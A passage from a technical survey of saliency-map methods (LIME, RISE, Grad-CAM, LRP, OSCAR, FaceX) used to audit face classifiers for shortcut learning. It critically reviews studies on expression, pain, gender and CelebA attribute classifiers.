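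However, agreement between LIME and RISE cannot rule out an error that both share. Covering the mouth with black or grey leaves a flat patch, and a network that responds to flat patches would distort both maps. Neither method can distinguish a network that needs both the mouth and the eyes from one that needs only one of them.

In the earlier example, a map from a method with many false alarms multiplied the odds of reliance by only 1.5. If LIME and RISE both had that method's error rates but made their errors independently, two maps that marked the mouth would multiply the odds by 2.25. If they always made the same errors, the factor would stay at 1.5. LIME and RISE are probably closer to the second case.

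The study contains better evidence that the maps reflect the networks. For "sad", each method marked different regions for AlexNet than for VGG19. If the maps reflected only the layout of a face or the effect of masking, they should have looked alike for both networks. The difference shows that the maps respond to something about the network, but not that they mark the right regions. Ramis and colleagues also judged all the similarities by eye from averaged maps, which smooth out most of the detail on which two methods could disagree.

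The one reported exception was "sad" on MuDERI, where LIME marked the forehead and the area around the nose, while RISE marked the eyes. Dropping LIME's negative weights could produce such a disagreement even if both methods worked perfectly. Suppose the forehead's effects cancel out across faces, as in the earlier averaging example, but have a positive-only average of 0.15, while the eyes raise the score by 0.1 on every face. LIME then ranks the forehead first, whereas RISE, which keeps the negative effects, ranks the eyes first. Publishing the negative weights would have shown whether this happened.

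### Marks on the hair and neck

In *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions* (2019), Weitz, Hassan and colleagues compared LIME with LRP, which does not mask anything. They adapted VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise people, to distinguish pain, happiness and disgust. The training frames came from BioVid, a collection of videos. Some of the videos show people in pain as a device heated their arms, and others show people posing emotions, including happiness and disgust. The best version of the network was right 67% of the time, and it labelled 28% of the happy faces "pain".

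On this network, LRP mostly marked the eyes, nose and mouth. LIME also marked parts of the face, but on some of the pain photographs it marked areas outside the face too, including part of the neck and some hair. Only the LIME maps marked areas outside the face, but Ramis and colleagues later cited the study as if both methods had exposed a reliance on the background.

The hair and neck could be a real shortcut, because all the pain frames came from one part of BioVid and all the others from another. If the lighting or the way people held their heads differed between the two parts, the network could have used that difference to recognise pain. But its mistakes suggest that it had no such reliable cue. It missed 31% of the pain frames, and a network that could recognise the recording session would seldom confuse pain with happiness.

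LIME could also have marked these areas by mistake. The maps showed only the five most important superpixels, which might have had small weights, and the network might have reacted to the grey patches that covered them. LRP's cleaner maps do not show whether LIME was wrong, since LRP marks the main features on most faces anyway. When two methods disagree, at least one map may be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

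The maps with negative weights were more informative. In one pain photograph, areas of the face lowered the score for "pain" while an area of hair raised it. A positive-only map would have marked the hair but not shown that the face lowered the score. An auditor who sees both can test a more specific suspicion, that the network labeled the face "pain" despite the expression.

Weitz and colleagues suggest that attention to the hair partly explains the network's poor accuracy. *Facial Emotion Recognition Under Mask Coverage Using a Data Augmentation Technique* (2023) makes a similar argument about people wearing face masks. Its LIME maps marked the eyes and upper face when a network was right, and "unimportant parts of the face" when it was wrong. Using saliency maps this way is appealing because it would let a user spot untrustworthy answers.

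A few examples cannot establish such a link. Someone who already knows that an answer is wrong may be quicker to call the marked region unimportant. A fair test would have people classify the maps without knowing which answers were correct, then compare how often odd regions appear for correct and wrong answers. On MuDERI, most of VGG19's predictions were wrong but its maps still marked the same parts of the face, which shows that the link can fail.

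### Networks that favour the mouth

The mouth stands out in many published maps, including those for expressions that people associate with other parts of the face. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found this when they applied LIME to twelve networks that recognised six expressions. Eleven had accuracies of 80% to 84%, and ResNet50 had 74%. Maps for the deeper networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet object recognition, highlighted the mouth for nearly every expression.

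To compare the networks with people, the team drew a mask for each expression from the psychologists Friesen and Ekman's descriptions of the facial movements involved. They turned each averaged map into a set of important pixels and measured its overlap with the mask by

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both the map and the mask}}{\text{area in either the map or the mask}}.$$

The average score was 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match, ranging from 0.18 for fear to 0.42 for disgust. Gaya-Morey and colleagues concluded that the networks recognise expressions quite differently from people.

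An average of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Two unrelated regions would have an overlap of about 0.25 if each covered 40% of a picture, and about 0.11 if each covered 20%. The masks also mark the parts of the face that move, which may not be the parts people look at. For happiness, the networks sensibly concentrated on the smile but scored only 0.19, partly because the mask included other areas that they neglected.

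A low overlap makes a map less plausible, but it does not mean that the network is wrong or the map is unfaithful. ResNet50 had the lowest accuracy but the second-highest overlap, 0.28. AlexNet was more accurate but had the lowest overlap, 0.21, so an auditor who used overlap to choose between the two would have picked the less accurate network.

A mark on the mouth for "sad" does not prove that the network uses a shortcut. The classifier has to choose among six answers, and a closed mouth with no smile is good evidence against happiness and most forms of surprise. That evidence raises the score for "sad" even if the mouth is not what makes the face look sad. The network would be using a shortcut if it relied on a feature of the mouth that happened to accompany sadness in the training photographs, but a map would mark the mouth in either case.

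A study of pain gives stronger evidence of a shortcut. In *Automated facial recognition system using deep learning for pain assessment in adults*, Sabater-Gárriz, Gaya-Morey and colleagues (2024) trained ten networks on 2,583 images from three pain databases and tested them on 109 images of adults with cerebral palsy, a condition that can affect control of the face. InceptionV3 was the most accurate, at 62.67%. AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50 and Xception classified most images as pain, so they were right on at least 80% of the images with pain but at most 20% of those without.

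Averaged LIME maps mostly marked the lower face, especially the mouth, for "pain" and the area around the eyes for "no pain". Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues suggest the networks learned to associate open mouths and visible teeth with pain. Many people in the test images had open mouths whether or not they were in pain, which would explain the false positives.

The test labels support the team's suspicion. Two physiotherapists scored each face for a lowered brow, raised cheeks or tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and closed eyes, but not for an open mouth. A network that relied on an open mouth would therefore be using a cue outside the definition of pain that the team used to judge its answers. Together, the maps, errors and labels support this explanation much more strongly than a mark on the mouth alone would. They do not prove it, because the maps cannot distinguish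 an open mouth from a raised upper lip.

The team also replaced everything behind the person with white before training and testing. This removed the background as a possible shortcut, but not differences in lighting or image quality between the databases. Some networks' maps changed between the general pain images and those of people with cerebral palsy. The maps for three small networks highlighted the forehead for "no pain" only in the cerebral palsy images, and the area highlighted for "pain" in ResNet50's maps moved from the middle of the face to the lower part.

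The maps of InceptionV3 and ResNet101V2 stayed much the same, which Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues took as a sign that people with and without cerebral palsy express pain similarly. Ramis and colleagues had instead argued that stable maps combined with falling accuracy meant that expressions differed. Stable maps are compatible with either conclusion, because two people can both express pain with their mouths but move them differently.

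Comparing networks trained on different groups of people can be more revealing. In *Analysis of Gender Differences in Facial Expression Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, Manresa-Yee, Ramis and Buades (2023) trained the same network design on AffectNet photographs of women, men or both. For each expression, they kept the numbers of photographs of women and men as close to equal as they could.

| Training faces | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men |
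|---|---|---|
| Both | 54.8% | 52.7% |
| Women only | 52.0% | 42.9% |
| Men only | 46.5% | 47.8% |

The network trained on women tended to label men "angry", while the one trained on men tended to label women "happy". This looks like a dependence on gender, which the accuracy figures and confusion tables show without any map. The LIME maps add some information about location, showing that the networks used common regions for happiness in women and men, though with different intensities, and that the important regions for disgust differed.

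Even so, the maps do not show whether these differences come from how women and men express disgust or from features such as beards and makeup. Each LIME map contained only the five most important superpixels, so weaker cues would be missing. Some of the higher accuracy of the network trained on both groups is also to be expected, because it had about twice as many training photographs.

### A map that fits rival explanations

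A dispute over a classifier of sexual orientation shows that a map does little to identify which cue a classifier uses when several cues occupy the same part of the face. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang used photographs from a dating website. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a heterosexual person, the classifier identified which was which 81% of the time for men and 71% for women.

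Kosinski and Wang tested what their sexual orientation classifier used by covering small parts of photographs and mapping how much the output changed, a simpler method related to LIME and RISE. The maps mainly marked parts of the face, such as the nose and eyes, rather than the background. Kosinski and Wang argued that the classifier used both fixed features, such as the shape of the nose, and changeable ones, such as grooming. They considered the results consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

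In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed that the classifier mostly picked up how people present themselves. Makeup and glasses change the area around the eyes. Camera angle changes the apparent shape of the whole face. For example, a photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter. According to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, the three researchers found that a handful of yes-or-no questions about presentation predicted sexual orientation almost as well as the software.

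The maps fit both accounts. A mark on the nose could mean that the classifier measures the nose's real shape or responds to camera distortion. A mark on the eyes could reflect their shape, eyeliner or a pair of glasses. The background is unmarked, which rules out one kind of shortcut but does not help to choose between these explanations.

Kosinski and Wang point to two later studies as successful replications. One of them, *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), tested similar methods on a new set of dating photographs, and its deep network predicted sexual orientation with 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. The predictions held up when Leuner changed a person's makeup, glasses, facial hair or head pose, and head pose was not correlated with sexual orientation in the data. These results count against the idea that any one of those cues explains the predictions.

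Leuner also trained a model on photographs so blurred that they contained little beyond colour and brightness, and it was still right for 63% of men and 72% of women. Such a model can hardly depend on the exact shape of the nose. Leuner left open how much of the accuracy came from facial structure and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle. The other replication, Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), attributes the signal to presentation in its title. Both studies support the claim that dating photographs contain predictive information, but that does not show which information the classifier uses.

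Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that research of this kind takes social phenomena out of context. The objection also applies to the maps. People choose dating photographs to appeal to a particular audience, so the photographs of gay and heterosexual people may differ in ways that their faces do not. A map computed from the photographs alone cannot distinguish these differences from differences between the faces.

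Whether makeup or camera angle counts as a shortcut depends on the claim the classifier is meant to support. Both are spurious if the claim is about hormones and facial structure, and a classifier that relies on them provides no evidence for that claim. But if the claim is a warning that software could expose people's sexual orientation from pictures they post online, makeup and camera angle are part of the danger, because the software would only need to work on such pictures.

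## Dataset-wide maps of face-attribute classifiers

An average map of many faces is more reliable than a single map, but an auditor needs something to compare it with. If the mouth is bright on the average map of a hair-colour classifier, for example, the auditor needs to know how bright it would be for a classifier that used only the hair. Several studies of CelebA therefore compare maps from thousands of faces with a reference such as an outline of the region the classifier should use, the map for another attribute, or the maps of a network trained on balanced data.

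None of these studies used LIME or RISE for its main results. Most used Grad-CAM and some used LRP, which need only a pass or two through the network per photograph. The studies' findings apply to LIME and RISE only where the argument does not depend on which method produced the map.

In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) show why a handful of maps is not enough. They trained a gender classifier on CelebA photographs in which 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. Grad-CAM marked the mouth inconsistently on six randomly chosen faces, so a person looking at only those maps could easily have missed that the classifier relied on lipstick.

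### Comparing an attribute's map with the "male" map

Serianni and colleagues measure the similarity of two maps with a score they call Attention-IoU. They first divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1. For two maps $P$ and $Q$ with values $P_k$ and $Q_k$ in cell $k$, the score is

$$\text{Attention-IoU}(P, Q) = \frac{\sum_k P_k Q_k}{\sum_k \left(\frac{P_k + Q_k}{2}\right)^2}.$$

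The mask score compares an attribute's map with a hand-checked outline of one feature, such as the mouth. The heatmap score compares the attribute's map with the same network's map for another attribute, in this case CelebA's label "male". Identical maps score 1 and maps that do not overlap score 0. Both scores are averages over the test photographs.

Scores on this scale can be higher than the actual overlap. If a map spreads its importance evenly over five regions of equal size, including the mouth, its mask score for the mouth is 0.5, although only a fifth of the importance is there. Similarly, two uniform patches of equal size that share half their area score 0.67.

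Serianni and colleagues first tested the mask score on Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the link between bird and background in the training pictures rose from none to perfect, the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 0.81 to 0.21. These are falls of 42% and 74%, although the paper describes them as almost exactly proportional. The score does move in the right direction when a network relies more on the background.

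For faces, they used CelebAMask-HQ, a subset of 30,000 CelebA photographs with outlines of facial parts, clothing and accessories. They averaged their results over 20 trained ResNet-50 networks. Their version of Grad-CAM explains the network's prediction whether it is positive or negative, so a map for "no lipstick" shows the evidence for that prediction. The table compares five attributes with "male". The correlation is the absolute correlation between the network's predictions for each attribute and for "male". The last column converts each heatmap score into the area that two flat patches of equal size would need to share to get the same score.

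| Attribute | Correlation with "male" | Heatmap score | Equivalent shared area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 | 89% |
| Moustache | 0.51 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 | 56% |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 | 48% |

Black hair had the lowest score of any attribute, at 0.63. Even that is equivalent to sharing 46% of the area, so a score should be judged against other attributes' scores, not against zero.

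The clearest case is the lipstick classifier, which should need only the lips, but its map also marked the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair. The map for "male" marked almost the same regions in almost the same proportions. Grad-CAM's coarseness might explain some importance on the nose, which is next to the mouth, but it can't easily explain the eyes and hair. The network probably judges lipstick partly by whether the face is a woman's.

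The map is also consistent with the network using mascara as a sign of lipstick, without judging gender at all, because people who wear lipstick often wear eye makeup too. Either cue would be a shortcut. A network that relied on gender would wrongly predict lipstick for women with eye makeup and bare lips. One that relied on mascara would make the same mistake and also miss women who wear only lipstick.

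Serianni and colleagues tested whether the mask score predicts which classifiers treat some groups badly. Across 17 attributes that have a matching outline, they found no strong relation between the score and accuracy on the worst group. The lipstick classifier, for example, had a low mask score but fairly high worst-group accuracy. One reason is that a shortcut causes errors only on people for whom it fails, and the test photographs may include hardly any of them. The calculation also left out any group that made up less than 1% of the test set, which probably excluded men wearing lipstick, on whom a gender shortcut would cause the most errors. The lipstick classifier's worst-group accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its map was wrong.

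### Two features in the same place

A high similarity between two maps can wrongly suggest that the network uses one attribute to recognise the other. The maps for eyeglasses and gender had a similarity of 0.86, but the network's predictions for the two attributes were only weakly correlated.

Serianni and colleagues suspected that both maps marked the eye area because glasses sit there and the eyes and eyebrows also help to tell men from women. The maps would then overlap even if the network used different features in that area. To check, they trained one set of gender classifiers only on faces with glasses and another only on faces without them. The two sets had very different maps. On faces with glasses, the classifiers relied mainly on the mouth instead of the eyes, apparently because the glasses hid the useful features around the eyes. Serianni and colleagues concluded that the 0.86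 came from two features in the same place, not from a bias.

This is probably right, but the retraining does not fully settle it. If everyone in a training set wears glasses, or nobody does, glasses cannot help predict gender, so any use the original network made of them would have disappeared in both retrainings. The experiment supports the view that the eyes contain other evidence of gender, which is enough to explain the overlap. The low correlation between the two answers and the almost perfect accuracy on eyeglasses make a large shortcut unlikely.

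The same problem would affect even a perfect LIME or RISE map. A counterfactual edit that removes the glasses but leaves the eyes unchanged would separate the two features more directly.

The moustache results are harder to interpret. Almost everyone with a moustache in CelebA is labelled male, but most men have none, so gender is useful mainly for ruling a moustache out. The heatmap scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.94 on faces labelled "not male", 0.84 on men with moustaches and 0.82 on men without. Serianni and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on gender when it decides that a woman has no moustache. Some of the overlap must have another cause, though, because checking for a moustache means examining the upper lip, and the "male" map also highlights the mouth.

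### Why blond hair and wavy hair differ

Blond hair and wavy hair have about the same correlation with gender, but the eyes and nose were much less important in the map for wavy hair than in the map for blond hair. This made the wavy-hair map less similar to the map for "male".

To test whether the imbalance in the training labels was responsible, Serianni and colleagues retrained the networks on selected photographs. They varied the correlation between each hair attribute and "male" from −0.5 to −0.1 and kept the number of photographs the same. For wavy hair, the heatmap score fell as the correlation weakened. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.785. For blond hair, τ was 0.007, so rebalancing had no detectable effect on the heatmap.

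Serianni and colleagues suggest that an unlabelled feature connects blond hair with the "male" map. They mention earlier research that found hidden biases in CelebA involving hair length and the amount of visible hair, but those would add importance to the hair, not the eyes. Eyebrow colour is another candidate, because it often matches hair colour and would put importance near the eyes however many blond men the training set contained. Sarridis and colleagues offer this explanation for why eyebrows stood out in one of their blond-hair experiments. If this explanation is correct, part of what looks like a gender shortcut in the blond-hair map is eyebrow colour, and adding photographs of blond men would not remove it.

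### Ranking the parts of the face

Attention-IoU gives a similarity to a chosen outline or attribute. The FaceX method instead ranks 19 regions, including each eye and eyebrow, the lips, hair, skin, earrings, necklace, clothing and background. For region $r$, it takes the average Grad-CAM value inside the region on each photograph, then averages over the $N_r$ photographs in which the region is present:

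$$\text{IoR}_r = \frac{1}{N_r} \sum_i \frac{\sum_{p \in R_{i,r}} G_i(p)}{|R_{i,r}|}.$$

$R_{i,r}$ is the set of pixels in region $r$ of photograph $i$, and $G_i(p)$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by the size of the region makes the scores of small regions, such as earrings, comparable with those of large ones, such as hair. Counting only the photographs that contain the region prevents accessories from getting low scores merely because few people wear them.

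FaceX also displays the small image patches with the highest values in each region, which partly helps to distinguish features that occupy the same place. If the top patches for the mouth all show smiles, the network is more likely to be using the smile than the lipstick. But a patch can contain both, and then the viewer has to guess which one mattered.

Sarridis and colleagues trained gender and age classifiers on subsets of CelebA in which one other attribute agreed with the label 99% of the time. They then tested whether the region corresponding to that attribute ranked near the top.

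| Attribute linked to the label | Rank for gender classifier | Rank for age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Smiling | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond hair | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

The lips ranked first for the gender classifier with the lipstick shortcut, which was not clear from the six separate maps. The worst result was for eyeglasses and gender, where the eyes, eyebrows and nose ranked above the glasses. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples, since only 3,114 training photographs showed glasses. Overlap may also have contributed, because a coarse Grad-CAM mark over the glasses also covers the eyes and the bridge of the nose, and small differences could determine which region ranks first.

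These ranks are an imperfect measure of how often the method succeeds because, as Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge, a network may not use the cue made available to it. The gender classifier with the earrings shortcut may have relied on lipstick instead, since many women in CelebA wear both and lipstick may be easier to learn. In that case, a low rank for earrings would be correct. The planted-shortcut experiments avoided this problem by directly checking the network's response to the cue.

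A high rank, by contrast, can appear even when no spurious link has been added to the training data. The lips also ranked first for a gender classifier trained on ordinary CelebA photographs, in which lipstick and gender are already strongly correlated. An auditor therefore could not tell from the rank whether the correlation in the training data was the natural one or 99%.

A comparison with a different training set is more informative. Sarridis and colleagues trained a gender classifier on FairFace, a collection balanced by race and gender, and tested it on the same CelebA faces. With this classifier, lips fell to 13th, necklaces fell from 3rd to 6th, earrings rose from 6th to 4th, and skin stayed 7th. This suggests that the CelebA-trained classifier relied unusually heavily on lips, but gives little reason to think the same of the other regions.

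Finding two shortcuts at once was harder. In 12 experiments, two attributes each agreed with the label 99% of the time. The better-ranked of the two regions had an average rank of 1.25, and the other averaged 6.67. Both were in the top three in only four experiments. With smiling and blond hair linked to gender, for example, one region ranked first and the other 11th. Sarridis and colleagues think the networks learned the easier cue and mostly ignored the other, which is plausible because either would have been enough to predict the label. An auditor who found and removed the first shortcut would then have to repeat the analysis to look for the second.

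### Comparing three networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that supplies the missing standard of comparison by training two extra networks. One learns the same task as the audited network from photographs balanced by gender, and the other learns to predict gender. If the audited network uses a gender shortcut, its maps should differ from the balanced network's by being more like the gender network's.

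For their CelebA test, they deliberately gave the audited network very unbalanced data on hair colour:

| Training photographs | Blond women | Blond men | Other women | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited network | 4,975 | 25 | 25 | 4,975 |
| Balanced and gender networks | 2,500 | 1,374 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The correlation between blond hair and gender has a magnitude of 0.99 in the audited network's photographs, but only about 0.3 in CelebA's full training set. This shortcut is therefore far stronger than one an ordinary CelebA classifier would learn.

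The method makes a Grad-CAM map for each of 1,000 test faces with each network. It divides each image into regions, averages the map within each region, and ranks the regions from most to least important. A network's profile is the median rank of each region across the faces. Ranking removes differences in scale between networks but discards how much more important one region is than the next.

All three profiles will be somewhat alike simply because all three networks look at faces. To remove this common part, the method predicts the audited profile from the balanced profile with a straight-line fit and keeps the errors, called residuals. It does the same for the gender profile. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is the partial correlation, which equals

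$$\rho_{AG \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AG} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{GB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{GB}^2)}},$$

where $A$, $G$ and $B$ stand for the audited, gender and balanced profiles, and each $\rho$ on the right is an ordinary correlation.

In a made-up example with five regions, Network 1 ranks the eyes and mouth above the hair. Network 2 correctly ranks the hair first and differs from the balanced network only in the order of the eyes and mouth.

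| Region | Balanced | Gender | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mouth | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neck | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ordinary correlation with the gender profile is 0.9 for Network 1 and 0.7 for Network 2. The partial correlations, 0.84 and 0.46, distinguish the networks more clearly, but 0.46 is still substantial for a network whose top region is the correct one. When the audited and balanced profiles are nearly identical, the residuals are tiny, and the partial correlation depends on their pattern but not their size. A high value is therefore good evidence of a shortcut only if these two profiles also differ noticeably.

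On CelebA, the partial correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet50 and 0.85 for an InceptionV3. Using superpixels instead of a square grid changed these figures by at most 0.01, because here the superpixels only summarise a finished map. They mattered much more in LIME, where they determined what the program hid.

Achara and colleagues also report how unlikely such correlations would be if the regions were shuffled at random. Those calculations probably overstate the certainty, because the last layer of a ResNet50 produces a grid of only 7 by 7 cells for a picture of this size, so neighbouring regions on the enlarged map are far from independent.

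A better test is whether the correlation falls when the shortcut weakens. When the number of blond men and of women who are not blond rose from 25 to 2,000 each, with the total kept at 10,000, accuracy on the worst group improved and the partial correlation went from strongly positive to negative. The regions contributing most to the correlation shifted from the lower face towards the hair. LRP maps for another architecture, VGG16, showed a similar contrast, with the audited and gender networks relying more on the face and the balanced network more on the hair.

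These results seem to conflict with the finding that rebalancing left the blond-hair map unchanged, but the studies covered different ranges of correlation. Serianni and colleagues reduced it from 0.5 to 0.1, while OSCAR's experiments went from 0.99 to 0.2. A network may rely on the face only when almost no counterexamples remain. The measures also differ. The heatmap score includes everything the blond-hair and "male" maps have in common, while OSCAR removes what the balanced network shares with them. If eyebrow colour is a useful cue to hair colour, the balanced network will use it too, so OSCAR will not count it as a shortcut.

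Achara and colleagues checked a popular alternative, which tests whether a network's internal features contain gender information. A simple classifier using late-layer features from the audited ResNet50 could rank a random man above a random woman 98.2% of the time, compared with 97.2% using features from the balanced network. Both networks could tell men from women, but only one had very poor accuracy on the minority groups, so finding gender information in a network's features proves little about how the network uses it.

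Finally, they reduced the influence of regions the method had linked to gender and increased that of regions linked to hair colour. They did this by adjusting the network's last grid of features, without retraining the network.

| Network | Worst-group accuracy before | After | After, with shuffled regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |

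The improvement for ResNet50 is large, and the shuffled maps show that it depended on choosing the right places. The improvement does not prove that the face regions alone caused the errors, because the same step also strengthened the hair regions. The team chose the strength of the adjustment using three quarters of the balanced test photographs and measured the result on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter was held out. An auditor without a balanced, labelled set could not tune the adjustment this way.

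Any map made from late layers has a further problem. By the end of a ResNet50, a cell in the position of the hair can contain information from almost the whole photograph, so weakening the cell over the mouth is not the same as hiding the mouth. LIME and RISE have an advantage here because they change the pixels themselves, although this exposes them to the problems of masking.

### Several shortcuts in one set of faces

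OSCAR combines all the faces into one profile, so it could miss a shortcut that affects only some of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) calculates the partial correlation separately for each face. It also reverses the roles of the balanced and gender networks to map the regions linked to the proper task. A program then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, and a face can belong partly to several.

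The study audited networks trained with 500 photographs in each minority group instead of 25. For most results, it used LRP with a ResNet-50 and a version of LRP adapted to vision transformers. On CelebA, the task maps concentrated on the hair and the shortcut maps on the lower part of the picture. Of the ten faces that best fitted one pattern, nine were misclassified, nine were men and eight were blond.

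To test whether the patterns could guide an inspection, the team measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test faces and used it to rank the other half. The top fifth of the ranking contained 63.5% of the transformer's errors and 59.3% of the ResNet's, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The ranking also beat chance when the maps came from transformer input sampling, which, like RISE, scores many incomplete versions of a picture.

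But a much simpler ranking did slightly better. Sorting the faces by how little the audited network's map resembled the balanced network's, after controlling for the gender network's map, put 64.8% and 63.5% of the errors in the top fifth. Sorting them by similarity to the gender network's map put only 36.5% and 35.0% there. The lower figures make sense because a network that relies on gender still classifies most blond women correctly, though for the wrong reason. An auditor who examines only mistakes will therefore miss many of the faces on which the network uses the shortcut.

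The team also masked an eighth of each photograph and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the four groups. The gap was initially 27.6 percentage points for the ResNet and 23.7 for the transformer. The table shows how many points the gap changed when the patterns determined which cells to mask.

| Cells masked | ResNet accuracy | ResNet gap | Transformer accuracy | Transformer gap |
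|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the shortcut | −0.7 | +1.2 | −0.8 | +4.4 |
| Linked to the task | −10.5 | +42.2 | −12.5 | +50.7 |
| Random, outside the shortcut cells | −2.4 | +10.9 | −1.8 | +8.8 |

Masking the supposed shortcut regions had less effect than masking random ones and didn't narrow the gap. This may be because gender cues are so widespread in a face that covering a few leaves plenty of others, as in the either-or classifier. Or some of the masked cells may have been unimportant. Achara and colleagues warn that a region contributes positively to the correlation whenever both networks rank it higher than predicted or both rank it lower. A patch of clothing that neither network uses can therefore appear on the shortcut map. The same warning applies to OSCAR's maps of the lower face.

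The second row is better evidence of the shortcut, even though it comes from masking the proper region. If the networks fall back on gender when they cannot see the hair, hiding it should hurt their performance most on blond men and on women who are not blond. The gap between groups did widen greatly. An auditor could run this test with a hair outline and gender labels, without a saliency map.

Adjusting the networks' internal features, as OSCAR did, narrowed the gap by an average of 7.7 points for the ResNet and 4.0 for the transformer. The results varied between training runs by about 5 and 4 points, respectively. These gains are much smaller than OSCAR's, partly because the networks started out less biased and partly because nobody tuned the adjustment's strength to the test data.

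### Finding the affected faces without gender labels

The methods so far require someone to know that gender might be the problem or to recognise the cue in a ranking. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) uses maps to help a program find the groups a classifier treats badly when no photograph has a gender label.

They first checked whether Grad-CAM maps of a blond-hair classifier fall on the face. A segmentation program outlined the hair and the face in each CelebA photograph. They kept the parts of the map above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated their overlap with each outline. On photographs that went against the correlation between hair color and gender, such as those of blond men, the map overlapped significantly more with the face than with the hair.

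This supports the idea that the network uses facial cues to gender, but Marani and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.7 by looking at the maps. A different threshold would change the size of the marked area and therefore the overlap. The test also required them to know which groups went against the correlation, and it would have counted a gender cue within the hair, such as its length, as proper evidence.

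The method removes the parts of each photograph that the map does not mark, then passes the rest to an existing program that searches for groups of similar photographs on which the classifier makes many errors. If the map for a blond man marks his face, the program receives mostly his face, which should make it easier to group him with other men. Marani and colleagues tried this with three programs and counted how many of the top ten photographs in each discovered group actually belonged to a group on which the classifier performed badly.

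| Program | Whole photographs | Marked parts only |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 87% | 90% |
| Bias-to-Text | 64% | 70% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% |

The maps helped a little, but the most successful program did not need them. These programs find bias mainly from the pattern of errors, so they require many photographs labeled with the correct answers to the classifier's task. They would work poorly on the lipstick classifier, because its shortcut fails on so few people that there may be no group of errors to find. Like LIME, the method also cannot detect cues that affect the whole picture, as Marani and colleagues point out.

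### What an auditor must know beforehand

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance |
|---|---|
| Attention-IoU, mask score | The proper region for the task, with its outline on every test face |
| Attention-IoU, heatmap score | A suspected attribute, with labels to train a classifier for it |
| FaceX | A list of facial regions and a program to outline them |
| OSCAR and the 2026 extension | A suspected attribute, labels for it, and enough counterexamples to train a balanced network |
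| ViG-Bias | Correct answers to the classifier's task, but no labels for the suspected attribute |

Only FaceX and ViG-Bias could plausibly reveal a shortcut that the auditor didn't already know about. In FaceX, the classifier trained on FairFace had high region scores for earrings, necklaces and eyeglasses, although nobody had planted a link between these accessories and gender. Sarridis and colleagues treat these as potential biases, since gender predictions should not depend on accessories. The biases are unconfirmed because the region scores don't show whether removing the accessories would change the prediction.

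OSCAR has the most demanding requirement, because it compares the biased network with one trained on balanced data. The method lacks that comparison if blond men are too rare for a developer to assemble a balanced training set. A developer who can assemble one could use the balanced network instead of the biased one, and would need the audit mainly to explain what went wrong.

An auditor could use LIME or RISE maps in most of these methods, though sometimes only with changes. The constant included in every RISE score would inflate Attention-IoU. Suppose a picture has three regions of equal size, and two classifiers each rely on a different one. If their RISE scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, their Attention-IoU is 0.96, higher than the match between lipstick and "male". Subtracting the constant 0.5 from every score reduces it to 0. The constant would not affect OSCAR, because adding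 the same number to every score does not change the ranks.

Computation is a bigger obstacle for OSCAR. With three networks, 1,000 test faces and 8,000 masks per face, RISE would need 24 million runs. LIME, with its usual 1,000 copies per face, would need 3 million.

LIME would fit FaceX particularly well, because the outlines of the facial parts could replace the superpixels. The weight for the lips would then apply to the whole lips on every face, so an auditor could average the weights across faces without first warping the faces to a standard shape. The effects of glasses and of the eyes behind them would still be hard to separate, since covering the glasses usually covers the eyes too.

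## Tests that remove, replace or edit parts of a face

If a saliency map marks the mouth as the most important region of a photograph, changing the mouth should change the classifier's score more than changing any other region. Some researchers use this idea to grade maps, by removing or replacing the regions that the maps mark. Others change a property of the face, such as hair length or makeup, and observe the classifier's answer without using a map.

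### Deletion and insertion scores

The deletion and insertion scores in the test on scanned pages come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced them along with RISE. To calculate the deletion score, a program ranks the pixels by their importance on the map, removes them in that order, and records the classifier's score along the way. If $a(p)$ is the score after the program has removed the top fraction $p$ of the pixels, then

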